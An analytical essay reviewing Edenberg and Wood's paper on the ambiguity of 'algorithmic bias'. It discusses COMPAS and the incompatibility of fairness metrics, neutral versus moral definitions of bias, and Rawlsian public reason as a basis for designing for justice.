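# "Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias: From Neutrality to Justice" by Elizabeth Edenberg and Alexandra Wood (2023)

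## The paper and the ideas of fairness it starts from

*Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* is a conference paper about what people mean when they call an algorithm biased. Elizabeth Edenberg, a philosopher at Baruch College in the City University of New York, and Alexandra Wood of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard, presented it in Montréal in August 2023 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. It fills pages 691 to 704 of the proceedings. Edenberg's other research, according to Baruch College's page *Elizabeth Frances Edenberg*, deals largely with how citizens who disagree deeply about morals and politics can still cooperate, and the second half of the paper draws on that work. The method is conceptual analysis with case studies. Edenberg and Wood examine how the word "bias" is used in other people's studies, court decisions, press reports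 and company statements, and they gathered no data of their own.

Edenberg and Wood start from two senses of "bias". The neutral sense, which is mainly what "neutrality" in the title refers to, covers any deviation from a standard, whether or not anything is wrong with it. The moral sense means prejudice, discrimination or other unjust treatment. Computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists switch between the two, and Edenberg and Wood think the confusion makes it harder to deal with clear cases of discrimination. They discuss two remedies. Disambiguating bias means saying which sense is at issue, whom the bias affects and where in a system's development it arises. Designing for justice means judging and building systems by explicit ideas of justice and equity instead of bias metrics. They find value in both remedies but also criticise both. Disambiguation tends to favour the neutral sense,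 which weakens public demands to end bias, while talk of justice can lead to endless argument over what justice requires. A company that has built a harmful system can use either remedy as an excuse.

### Three vocabularies

Computer scientists usually turn a question about fairness into a fairness metric, a mathematical measure of how a system's results or errors differ between groups or individuals. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan listed twenty-one fairness definitions in a 2018 tutorial. One of the two that matter most here is statistical bias, the difference between an estimator's expected value and the true value of what it estimates. Statistical bias can exist without anyone being wronged, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy on average.

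Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds as the condition that a prediction is independent of group membership once the true outcome is fixed. Among applicants who will repay, a lender must approve the same fraction of each group, and the same holds among those who will default. The lender cannot meet this condition just by deleting race from the data, because other facts, such as a ZIP code, carry much of the same information.

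American lawyers divide discrimination differently, into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex, as when an algorithm explicitly uses the attribute or was designed to sort people by it. Disparate impact requires no such intent. It occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer or lender has no business justification for it. The founding case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), in which Black employees at a power plant challenged a rule that required a high school diploma or a pass in intelligence tests for hiring or transfer. Neither requirement was meant to measure ability to do a particular job. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form but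 discriminatory in operation" unless business necessity justifies them (Teaching American History, *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*).

Federal agencies have turned against disparate impact since the paper came out. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for programmes that receive federal money, as Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*. In a June 2026 opinion, the department called the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional because, it said, they pressed employers into racial discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission, whose call for companies to test their algorithms Edenberg and Wood cite, has also abandoned disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Employers can still be liable under Title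 VII because the June opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A case on the doctrine is heading to the Supreme Court, Law360's *Employment Authority* reports.

Philosophers of justice ask whether institutions distribute rights, duties and opportunities on terms that free and equal people could accept. Edenberg and Wood take this standard from John Rawls and hold that it also applies to algorithms, since these now influence decisions about credit, housing, jobs and criminal justice.

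The paper also uses a distinction between two kinds of harm that the scholar Kate Crawford drew in a 2017 lecture. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from people because of their group, as when a woman gets a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in ways that reinforce its subordination. One of the paper's examples is writing "athlete" for men and "female athlete" for women, which makes men the norm and women the exception. An auditor can compare two credit limits, but the damage done by "female athlete" builds up slowly over millions of uses, and there is no obvious error rate to compute for it. Crawford complained that most technical work on fairness deals only with allocative harm, and Edenberg and Wood take up her complaint.

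### COMPAS

The best-known dispute over a fairness metric concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Race is not among its 137 questions. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that started the dispute, opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a black eighteen-year-old with juvenile misdemeanours on her record, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white man of 41 who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools of about the same value, and scored 3. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft. Such scores could matter a great deal in court. A Wisconsin judge who had seen a defendant's score rejected a plea deal for a year in jail and imposed two years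 in prison, which he later cut to eighteen months.

Two arrests prove little, so the reporters also compared the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. They counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The tool had wrongly flagged 44.9 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5 percent of the white defendants who did not. It had also given low scores to 28.0 percent of the black defendants who did reoffend and 47.7 percent of the white defendants who did. These figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Northpointe's defence rests on another comparison from the same analysis, in which 63 percent of the flagged black defendants and 59 percent of the flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for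 both groups.

Both sides' calculations were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings occur together. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 people illustrates the reason. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. A tool flags 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and in each group 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

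| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The tool looks fair by two measures, but among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be flagged. If a flag adds twelve months to a sentence, these people serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group A and 0.6 in group B.

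Chouldechova's identity puts this in general form. Write p for the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends; PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend; FNR for the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders the tool misses; and FPR for the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels. In the example, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups, so the whole gap comes from p/(1 − p), which is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

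Adjusting the tool to equalize false positive rates makes it unequal in another way. Suppose its designers lower group A's rate to 5 percent and keep flags 80 percent reliable. Under the identity, the tool can then catch only 20 percent of group A's reoffenders, 100 people out of 500, while it still catches 80 percent of group B's. They can't raise group B's rate to 20 percent instead at that reliability, because the tool would have to catch 640 reoffenders in a group that has 200. If they give up equal reliability, they can raise it by flagging another 120 people in group B who would not reoffend. Both error rates then match, but a flagged person has an 80 percent chance of reoffending in group A and a 50 percent chance in group B. The formula allows equal error rates and equal reliability together only if the base rates are equal or a flag is never wrong, so that 1 − PPV is zero.

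In the Broward data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that if a flag had to be equally reliable for both groups, lowering the black false positive rate to the white one would mean missing about 70 percent of black reoffenders. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the reliability differ, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each group. But choosing the cut-off by a defendant's race explicitly uses a protected attribute, which is how Edenberg and Wood describe disparate treatment.

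Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for probability scores. They considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people given a 30% risk score reoffend. Average scores must also be equal across groups among people who reoffend, and equal across groups among people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. This applies whether a machine or a panel of judges assigns the scores. Edenberg and Wood describe a limit on satisfying several group definitions of fairness at once, without mentioning these exceptions. Their statement is too broad, though base rates do differ in most disputed cases.

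A second weakness in Edenberg and Wood's account of COMPAS is their claim that it did well on statistical bias because its scores were only slightly less predictive for black men than for white men. The source seems to be a 2009 study by Northpointe's co-founder and two colleagues, which ProPublica reports as finding 67 percent accuracy for black men and 69 percent for white men. Those percentages measure ranking, meaning how often, when only one of a pair of defendants reoffends, that defendant has the higher score. Statistical bias is about the level of an estimate. If ten points were added to every black defendant's estimated risk, their ranking among themselves would not change, but the group's average estimate would rise by ten points. Similar accuracy in two groups is therefore no evidence of low statistical bias in either. Calibration would have been better evidence, and Chouldechova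 did find that COMPAS was roughly calibrated, with defendants who had the same score reoffending at about the same rate whatever their race. The slip is odd in a paper about the problems caused by confusing different senses of "bias", but Edenberg and Wood's conclusion still holds, since a tool can pass a respectable statistical test and still concentrate its false alarms in one group.

Edenberg and Wood have a stronger case when they say that statistical bias takes no account of bias in the underlying data. The records show arrests, but the question was about offences. They point to heavier policing of black neighbourhoods and to racial profiling, both of which raise the number of rearrests. Chouldechova makes a related point, citing FBI figures that police clear 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the chance of being caught differs by group, comparisons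 based on arrests may mislead. A tool could then predict rearrest with no statistical bias and still be wrong about who offends. Neither paper measures how much of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing.

### Normative reduction

Edenberg and Wood call the tendency to reduce questions of fairness to questions about bias metrics "normative reduction". They criticize it as a habit of the whole field, which attends to the measurable part of a problem and puts off the rest. They concede that individual scholars often admit the limits of metrics. Chouldechova, for example, writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one definition over another. Philosophers have noticed the habit too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the widespread assumption that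 fairness needs a formula largely to the COMPAS dispute, and cites Ben Green and Lily Hu, who object that a conflict between statistics does not make fairness impossible. Regulators are also drawn to what is easy to measure. Narayanan, whom Edenberg and Wood quote, thinks disparate impact became the usual test for unintentional algorithmic discrimination partly because it is easy to compute from existing data at a single point in time.

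Edenberg and Wood argue against this habit by citing the statistician John Tukey, who wrote in 1962 that "an approximate answer to the right question" is far better than an exact answer to the wrong one. For them, the right question is what an algorithm does to people and whether that is just, even if the answer is vague. Tukey's maxim is good advice, but it doesn't identify the right question, and exact answers have their uses. Northpointe had to answer the complaint about COMPAS because a count of false positives supported it. No such count can settle, though, whether a county should use a forecast of rearrest to decide who waits for trial in jail.

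## The senses of "bias" and the case against a neutral definition

Edenberg and Wood build on two earlier attempts to classify bias in computer systems. The first is Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). According to Stinson's *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), Friedman and Nissenbaum set aside the value-neutral sense familiar to statisticians and studied "bias of moral import", which they equated with unfair discrimination. They divided it into three kinds by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers, as when a bank builds its old prejudice against a neighbourhood into its lending software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as a screen too small to show every option. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, as when it gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

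Real cases don't always fit a single category. Stinson's example is Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps during car rides and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app favoured them. That could be preexisting bias, because the inequality was already there, technical bias, because the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent bias, because the designers misjudged who would use it. Edenberg and Wood note Nissenbaum's later view that trying to "solve bias" is a "seductive diversion" from asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

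The philosophers Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use a wider definition, in which bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. Danks and London cite figures showing that women made up 7.8 percent of American aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both percentages are far from women's share of the population, but whether either is a moral bias depends on what caused the gap and what a just distribution of jobs would look like. They then list five places where a deviation can enter.

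| Source | How the deviation arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data do not match the standard that matters | A self-driving car meant for the whole United States learns only in Pittsburgh and picks up local customs |
| Algorithmic focus | The algorithm uses information it should not, or ignores information that would help | A hiring model takes account of an attribute that the law puts off limits |
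| Algorithmic processing | The algorithm's own calculations depart from a neutral treatment of the data | An autonomous weapon has a rule against firing near a UNESCO historical site |
| Transfer context | People use the system outside the setting it was meant for | An American self-driving car goes to Britain, where people drive on the left |
| Interpretation | A user or another system misreads the output | A surveillance system treats uncertainty about someone's identity as a sign of wrongdoing |

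The five "meanings" of bias that Edenberg and Wood describe are more accurately sources of bias. A deviation arising from any of them can be statistical, moral or legal, so knowing that a system's bias came from its training data does not tell us whether anyone was wronged.

### What the neutral definition is good for

Statisticians often accept bias on purpose. Suppose a small hospital wants to know its true readmission rate. Its own records give an unbiased estimate, but they cover so few patients that the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The national average has negligible random error but is 6 points above the hospital's true rate. Averaging the two gives an estimate that is biased, because it is 3 points too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 5 points. Mean squared error, the usual measure of how far an estimate misses, equals the square of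 the bias plus the variance. It drops from 0² + 10² = 100 to 3² + 5² = 34, so the biased estimate is much more accurate by this measure, and its bias wrongs nobody.

Danks and London also want to describe cases in which a statistical bias serves a moral end, such as in an algorithm that allocates health care. Say that two groups of patients are equally ill, but one group received 60 percent of past specialist referrals. A model that reproduces the records will keep referring patients 60 to 40. Its developers could instead train it on data adjusted to 50 to 50. The model would then deviate from the records but meet the norm of equal care for equal need. Edenberg and Wood mention a similar proposal by the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who argued for "algorithmic affirmative action" to remedy past discrimination. With a neutral definition, one can say that a deliberate statistical bias corrects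 a moral one, and see why trying to remove every bias might do harm. Danks and London conclude that calling an algorithm biased is uninformative unless one names the standard it deviates from.

Researchers often fail to do so. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in software that processes human language, and found that the majority "fail to engage critically" with what bias is. Different authors had used "racial bias" to describe programs that placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, gave sentences different emotional scores depending on the names in them, or rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. Some of these papers were about prejudice expressed in a text, and others were about prejudice against its writer.

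Edenberg and Wood cite this survey and add that such papers "often" describe bias vaguely or not at all. The counts are lower than that suggests, since only 16 percent gave vague reasons or none for their concern, though 32 percent gave no apparent ethical reason and often worried about performance instead. A more serious problem is that 30 papers named allocative harm as a motive, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues also excluded papers that used "bias" in a purely technical sense, so all the confusion they found is within the moral sense, and separating that sense from the neutral one would not resolve it. They go further and recommend that authors state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

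A review by Nanayakkara and colleagues, which Edenberg and Wood also cite, provides better evidence that people mix up the two senses. The reviewers read the statements about social impact that researchers attach to AI conference papers, and could not always tell whether an author meant bias in a societal or a technical sense. For *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues ran a topic model, a program that groups documents by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 papers and kept 18 topics. Some groups of researchers treat bias as discrimination, while others treat it as a parameter to tune. These different uses don't always cause confusion, though. One topic includes work on the "bias field" in MRI scans, an unevenness in brightness that the people correcting it are unlikely to confuse with discrimination.

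### The argument about round squares

Edenberg and Wood agree that scholars should be clearer. What they oppose is getting there by turning "bias" into a neutral umbrella term. Their argument has four premises:

1. When the public calls for an end to algorithmic bias, it typically means an end to prejudice and injustice.
2. If "bias" means any deviation from a standard, some bias is harmless and some is unavoidable.
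3. A call to end bias then asks for the impossible, like a call for round squares.
4. People who resist change can dismiss the call on that ground.

Edenberg and Wood conclude that the neutral definition weakens calls for justice, even though most scholars who use it want algorithms to meet moral standards.

Edenberg and Wood cite no survey of what the public means by "bias". They are probably right about the people who objected to COMPAS, but in public debate the word also means political slant. Their own paper quotes OpenAI's February 2023 response to users who found its systems' outputs "politically biased". This sense has since become federal policy. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its main target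 is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists the incorporation of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Many people would use these concepts to explain algorithmic bias, but the order treats building them into a model as a bias.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with the two unbiased AI principles. Agencies must also give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo lapses after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter from May, restates that agencies must enforce both principles in procurement.

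The order supports Edenberg and Wood in one respect, because it clearly uses "bias" to condemn. But it condemns something other than what they have in mind, so if the word keeps its moral force, people who reject their idea of justice can use that force too. The neutral definition is useful here. Among other things, the order objects that an image model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was trained to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Both sides could agree that such pictures deviate from the historical record, and then argue about whether any moral aim justifies the deviation. If each side uses "bias" only for what it condemns, they will have trouble stating what they disagree about.

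The neutral definition implies that some bias is harmless, as the hospital's estimate shows. Danks and London argue that some bias is also unavoidable. Suppose an employee's sex carries statistical information about job performance but is morally irrelevant to it. A model that uses sex breaks a moral norm, while one that ignores it departs from the best statistical prediction, so no model can satisfy both standards. Danks and London say that in such cases it is no longer clear what "unbiased" means.

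The problem is the comparison to round squares. Danks and London have shown that nobody can end every deviation from every standard at once, but a protester who wants to end bias is not asking for that. Danks and London keep "moral bias" as a separate category, so in their vocabulary the protester wants to end moral bias, which is not a contradictory demand. People may still disagree about which moral standard applies, but that is an ethical dispute that a neutral definition didn't create. For example, a self-driving car that protects its passengers first is biased to someone who counts all lives equally, and unbiased to someone who thinks passengers have a special claim.

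The dismissal therefore depends on switching between senses of "bias" partway through. A campaign against stress at work does not fail because every bridge is under stress. Edenberg and Wood could answer that a bad argument can still be effective, particularly when the people making it run the systems in question and know the technical vocabulary. That is a fair reply, but it rests on a prediction about what people will do, and there is little evidence for it. Edenberg and Wood name no one who has dismissed a complaint this way. In their later case study of the avatar app Lensa, the company gives a different excuse, blaming society's biases.

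Stinson does document a dismissal, but of nearly the opposite kind. In June 2020 a program for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems are biased when their data are biased. Others go further and say that an algorithm cannot be biased because it is mathematics, and mathematics is objective; one headline writer mocked critics for "claiming math is racist". These people deny that the algorithm has any bias, whereas Edenberg and Wood's imagined opponent says that every algorithm has some. The neutral definition is awkward for the deniers, since an algorithm can obviously deviate from a standard. A small counterexample also comes from legal practice. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (2026) calls a system's built-in tendency toward the right kind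 of result an "intended and desirable" bias. It also warns lawyers that statistical bias, though not inherently prejudicial, can lead to discriminatory outcomes.

Even proof of misuse would not make Danks and London's definition false, because they openly choose it. They acknowledge that "bias" often has a negative connotation in English and say that they will use the word in an older way. A definition adopted for a purpose can only be more or less useful, so the harm that Edenberg and Wood predict is a relevant objection. But that harm has to be weighed against the clarity gained in cases like the health-care model, and Edenberg and Wood do not attempt this.

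### Bias as broken symmetry

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, want a definition that fits the way people already talk. They consider Danks and London's too broad, because if any deviation from a standard is a bias, then every crime is a bias, and so is an athlete's performance in failing a tryout that only 2 percent of candidates pass. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". This covers a coin that lands heads too often, which is biased but not blameworthy. It also covers a bathroom scale that reads heavy, since it errs more in one direction than the other, and a landlord who turns away black applicants but accepts similar white ones, since he treats like people differently.

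Waters and Honenberger judge whether a bias is unacceptable in a second step, and they give three reasons why it may be: it makes a system less accurate about something it is supposed to represent, distributes resources unfairly, or departs from a valid rule of procedure. These reasons can overlap. In one of their examples, a charity has promised to rank requests for emergency food by severity of need and then by distance, but it puts requests from certain places at the bottom however severe the need. The charity breaks its own rule and may also treat the applicants unfairly. Waters and Honenberger add that even an unfair inequality can be acceptable if the system also benefits the worst-off and no fairer system is feasible. Here they refer to Rawls, on whom Edenberg and Wood also draw.

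This definition seems to make "end all bias" an even worse slogan, because the world is full of asymmetries and, as Waters and Honenberger point out, a system without any would misdescribe it. They suggest turning the slogan into a specific complaint by asking whether the asymmetry is inaccurate, unfair or improper. Their definition still leaves the hard question of what counts as "contextually relevant". In the COMPAS dispute, equally reliable flags were one symmetry and equal error rates another, and Chouldechova's result shows that the tool could not have both. Someone has to decide which equality the defendants were owed, because the definition doesn't settle it.

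All these philosophers would give a developer similar practical advice. Danks and London say to name the standard, and Waters and Honenberger say to name the symmetry and what is wrong with breaking it. Edenberg and Wood grant that statistical bias can be morally neutral, and at the end they recommend that researchers replace "bias" with more exact words such as "prejudice", "discrimination" and "statistical weighting". The public would still use "bias", but the word would have no technical sense for an opponent to exploit. The substitutes have their own problems, however. "Prejudice" suggests an attitude, so it fits a designer better than software. "Discrimination" already has a harmless meaning in statistics, where it is a score's ability to rank people correctly. Northpointe's accuracy figures measured that ability, so a defender of COMPAS could use the statistical sense to argue that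 a good risk score should discriminate.

### Neutral words and neutral systems

Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, considers what makes a system neutral, which is a separate question from whether a word is neutral. On this account, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim do not affect how it delivers its results. A search engine's aim is relevance, so one that favours its owner's products over more relevant pages is not neutral. The standard example is Foundem, a British price-comparison site that fell from Google's top three results to positions in the 70s after Google changed its algorithm in June 2006. Its founders' complaint led the EU to fine Google €2.42 billion.

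Phillips-Brown argues that a neutral search engine is impossible because relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and covers an obscure storm, while another is brief but discusses Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, and the second covers something more salient. Relevance alone doesn't determine how much each quality should count, so some other value must. Phillips-Brown accepts that the searcher's purpose sometimes settles the matter, but not for a child who simply wants to explore the topic. Phillips-Brown holds that the same reasoning applies to most of the algorithms with growing power over people's lives. It would also rule out full neutrality in a language model, since even a truthful answer has to put some facts first. The White House's rule doesn't require full neutrality, because developers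 may build in a partisan judgment if the user asked for it or can readily see it.

People take different positions on whether the definition of "bias" should be neutral and whether systems should be. Danks and London define "bias" neutrally but think a neutral system would sometimes be a mistake. The White House uses the word as a criticism and wants neutral systems. Edenberg and Wood want neither a neutral definition nor neutral systems, since they ask developers to build for a more just society than the present one.

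Phillips-Brown considers neutrality neither good nor bad in itself. Many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, which is a departure from neutrality that few people would want to undo. A neutral rule can also do harm. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had none at first. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start. Stinson had once supervised a university exam in the room for the last part of the alphabet, where nearly all the students whose names began with Z were Asian. The desks and lighting were as good as in the other rooms, and the alphabetical sorting disadvantaged nobody.

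## Justice as the alternative, and the problem of disagreement

Toronto's alphabetical rule treated every letter alike, and its harm shows only when someone asks which children went without a teacher. Designing for justice starts with such questions. Edenberg and Wood find this approach in several earlier works. In the principles of design justice, Sasha Costanza-Chock asks designers to examine how their usual practices help reproduce oppression and to change the values that guide their designs. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang propose algorithmic reparation, which aims to name, unmask and undo both allocative and representational harms. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green widens the analysis from a single decision to the social relations and structures around it to judge when a mathematical definition of fairness is appropriate.

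### COMPAS without the racial gap

Arvind Narayanan, who listed the twenty-one fairness definitions in 2018, has since come to think they matter little. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, and asks whether the courts' use of it would then be just. Someone who judged the tool only by the gap in its error rates would have no complaint left, but other objections would remain. A judge who jails a defendant before trial because of a forecast is acting on a crime that has not happened, and arguably fails to treat the defendant as someone who can choose not to commit it. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Jailing people also harms those around them, most of all in communities where many are already in prison. And using the scores may delay deeper reforms. Narayanan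 claims only that the argument over racial disparities has drawn attention away from these objections, not that they succeed.

Hiring software raises the same issue. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. When reporters in Germany digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, a program called Retorio gave the applicant a much higher score. A program like that could pass a bias audit if bookshelves were equally common in every group. Narayanan thinks it would still demean applicants, whose prospects would depend on learning how to raise their scores. Employers mostly use such tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. The usual definitions of fairness can't capture that pattern because each applies to only one system at a time.

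### The risk of another endless debate

Edenberg and Wood favour the turn to justice but expect disagreement about what justice requires. People who call for equality must say what they want to equalise and why. A city that wants equal schools could spend the same on every pupil, or spend more on pupils who start behind. Philosophers have argued over such choices for decades. Computer scientists might try to put each theory of justice into mathematics, which would produce another long list of competing definitions. Edenberg and Wood fear that people will use these debates as an excuse to avoid accountability even for clear harms.

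They give no example of a company doing this. Narayanan describes a related tactic, in which companies took up the fairness movement's language, renamed the subject "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", and then adopted principles so vague that technical tweaks and self-regulation could satisfy them. Companies could presumably do the same with the language of justice.

### Rawls's answer

Edenberg and Wood answer the worry with ideas from Rawls, beginning with the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. They do know general facts, including that resources are scarce and that racial and gender discrimination exist. They should therefore choose principles they could accept even if they turned out to be among the worst off. Edenberg and Wood cite the legal scholar Julie Suk for the idea that such people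 may choose antidiscrimination law. For instance, someone who might turn out to be a Black worker without a diploma has good reason to reject the diploma rule in *Griggs*.

Rawls also held that any theory of justice must fit our considered convictions, the moral judgements in which we are most confident, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If a theory cannot show why racial discrimination is wrong, we should revise the theory. This undercuts the excuse that Edenberg and Wood fear, which relies on the idea that we must settle on a theory before we can condemn anything.

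In later work, Rawls argued that moral disagreement is normal wherever people can think and speak freely. Decent people who reason responsibly still reach different views, so a society cannot wait for them to converge, but it can agree on fair terms of cooperation. Under Rawls's idea of public reason, coercion must be justified by reasons that citizens with different moral views can recognise, such as appeals to freedom, equality and fairness. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher David Estlund. Even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, the state could not justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine.

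Binns applied public reason to algorithms six years before Edenberg and Wood. On this account, a bank that uses an automated system to refuse a loan owes the applicant a justification that any reasonable person could accept, and saying only that a neural network produced the answer may not be enough. The same standard also rules out some complaints. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a letting agency removes that preference from its scoring software. Tenants who lose their advantage have no valid complaint, because others never had to accept religion as a reason for favouring them.

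Philosophers have mainly used public reason to judge coercion by the state, though Binns notes that some extend it to private bodies. A county that jails people because of a score clearly exercises coercive power, and so does a regulator who orders a company to change its photo app, but the company does not do so by selling the app. Edenberg and Wood discuss public and private systems together and do not say which of them the requirement covers.

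Edenberg and Wood say that applying Rawls's theory to algorithms is beyond the scope of their paper. They still expect public reason to help with "adjudicating continued areas of disagreement", but offer no procedure for doing so. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute, for instance, appealed to a kind of equality, which is a public reason, so public reason allows both arguments and doesn't settle which is right.

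Narayanan gives another hard case. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and the company said it based the choice on cost and efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one of those neighbourhoods. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but doubts that scholars can say how much of the country's past injustice Amazon must repair. Narayanan leaves that question to democratic politics, which includes public argument as well as elections. Rawls could largely agree, since his idea of public reason concerns the kind of reasons citizens should offer each other and leaves the decision to them. But redistribution is unpopular in the United States, and Narayanan warns that even a brilliantly argued standard will meet fierce resistance if the public dislikes it.

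One study that Narayanan describes comes close to using the original position. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail, so respondents had to imagine themselves on both sides of a detention decision. Their answers implied that even a short time in jail is so grave a harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The respondents knew their own race and income, which Rawls would have hidden from them, but the study still gives an empirical reason to think that using COMPAS to detain people before trial would be unjust even if there were no racial gap.

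### A narrower use of public justification

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer start from a similar idea in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (*Bioethics*, November 2025) but reach a much narrower conclusion. Like Edenberg and Wood, whom they do not mention, they object to a neutral definition of "bias". They argue that if the word lost its negative connotation, a strong social norm against discrimination might weaken.

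Muralidharan and colleagues argue that calling an algorithm biased condemns it, so people who do so publicly are demanding that someone fix it, restrict its use or compensate those it harmed. Regulators, writers of guidelines and campaigners have or seek power over others, so they may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are bullying people. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it would persist among properly motivated people who reason flawlessly from equally good evidence. Muralidharan and colleagues think that some vaccine mandates and carbon taxes are beyond reasonable disagreement. Where reasonable disagreement remains, they would follow the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories.

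Their main example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Trained graders detect 90 percent of the cases that need a specialist. Suppose 100 people from an ethnic group M and 100 people from the rest of the population attend screening, and all 200 have disease that needs a specialist.

| | Detected in group M | Detected in the rest | May critics call it biased? |
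|---|---|---|---|
| Graders alone | 90 | 90 | – |
| First algorithm | 97 | 100 | No |
| Second algorithm | 89 | 100 | Yes |

The first algorithm helps both groups but opens a gap between them. Strong egalitarians think this makes it wrong to use. Moderate egalitarians count the gap as one thing wrong with the algorithm, even if the overall gain justifies using it. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, may accept the gap because group M also gains. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and 97 percent plausibly is enough. Classical liberals, who support a basic safety net, can say the same, and libertarians don't object because they see no force or deception. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that at least one of the theories on which the algorithm is unobjectionable is reasonable, and that critics therefore should not call it biased.

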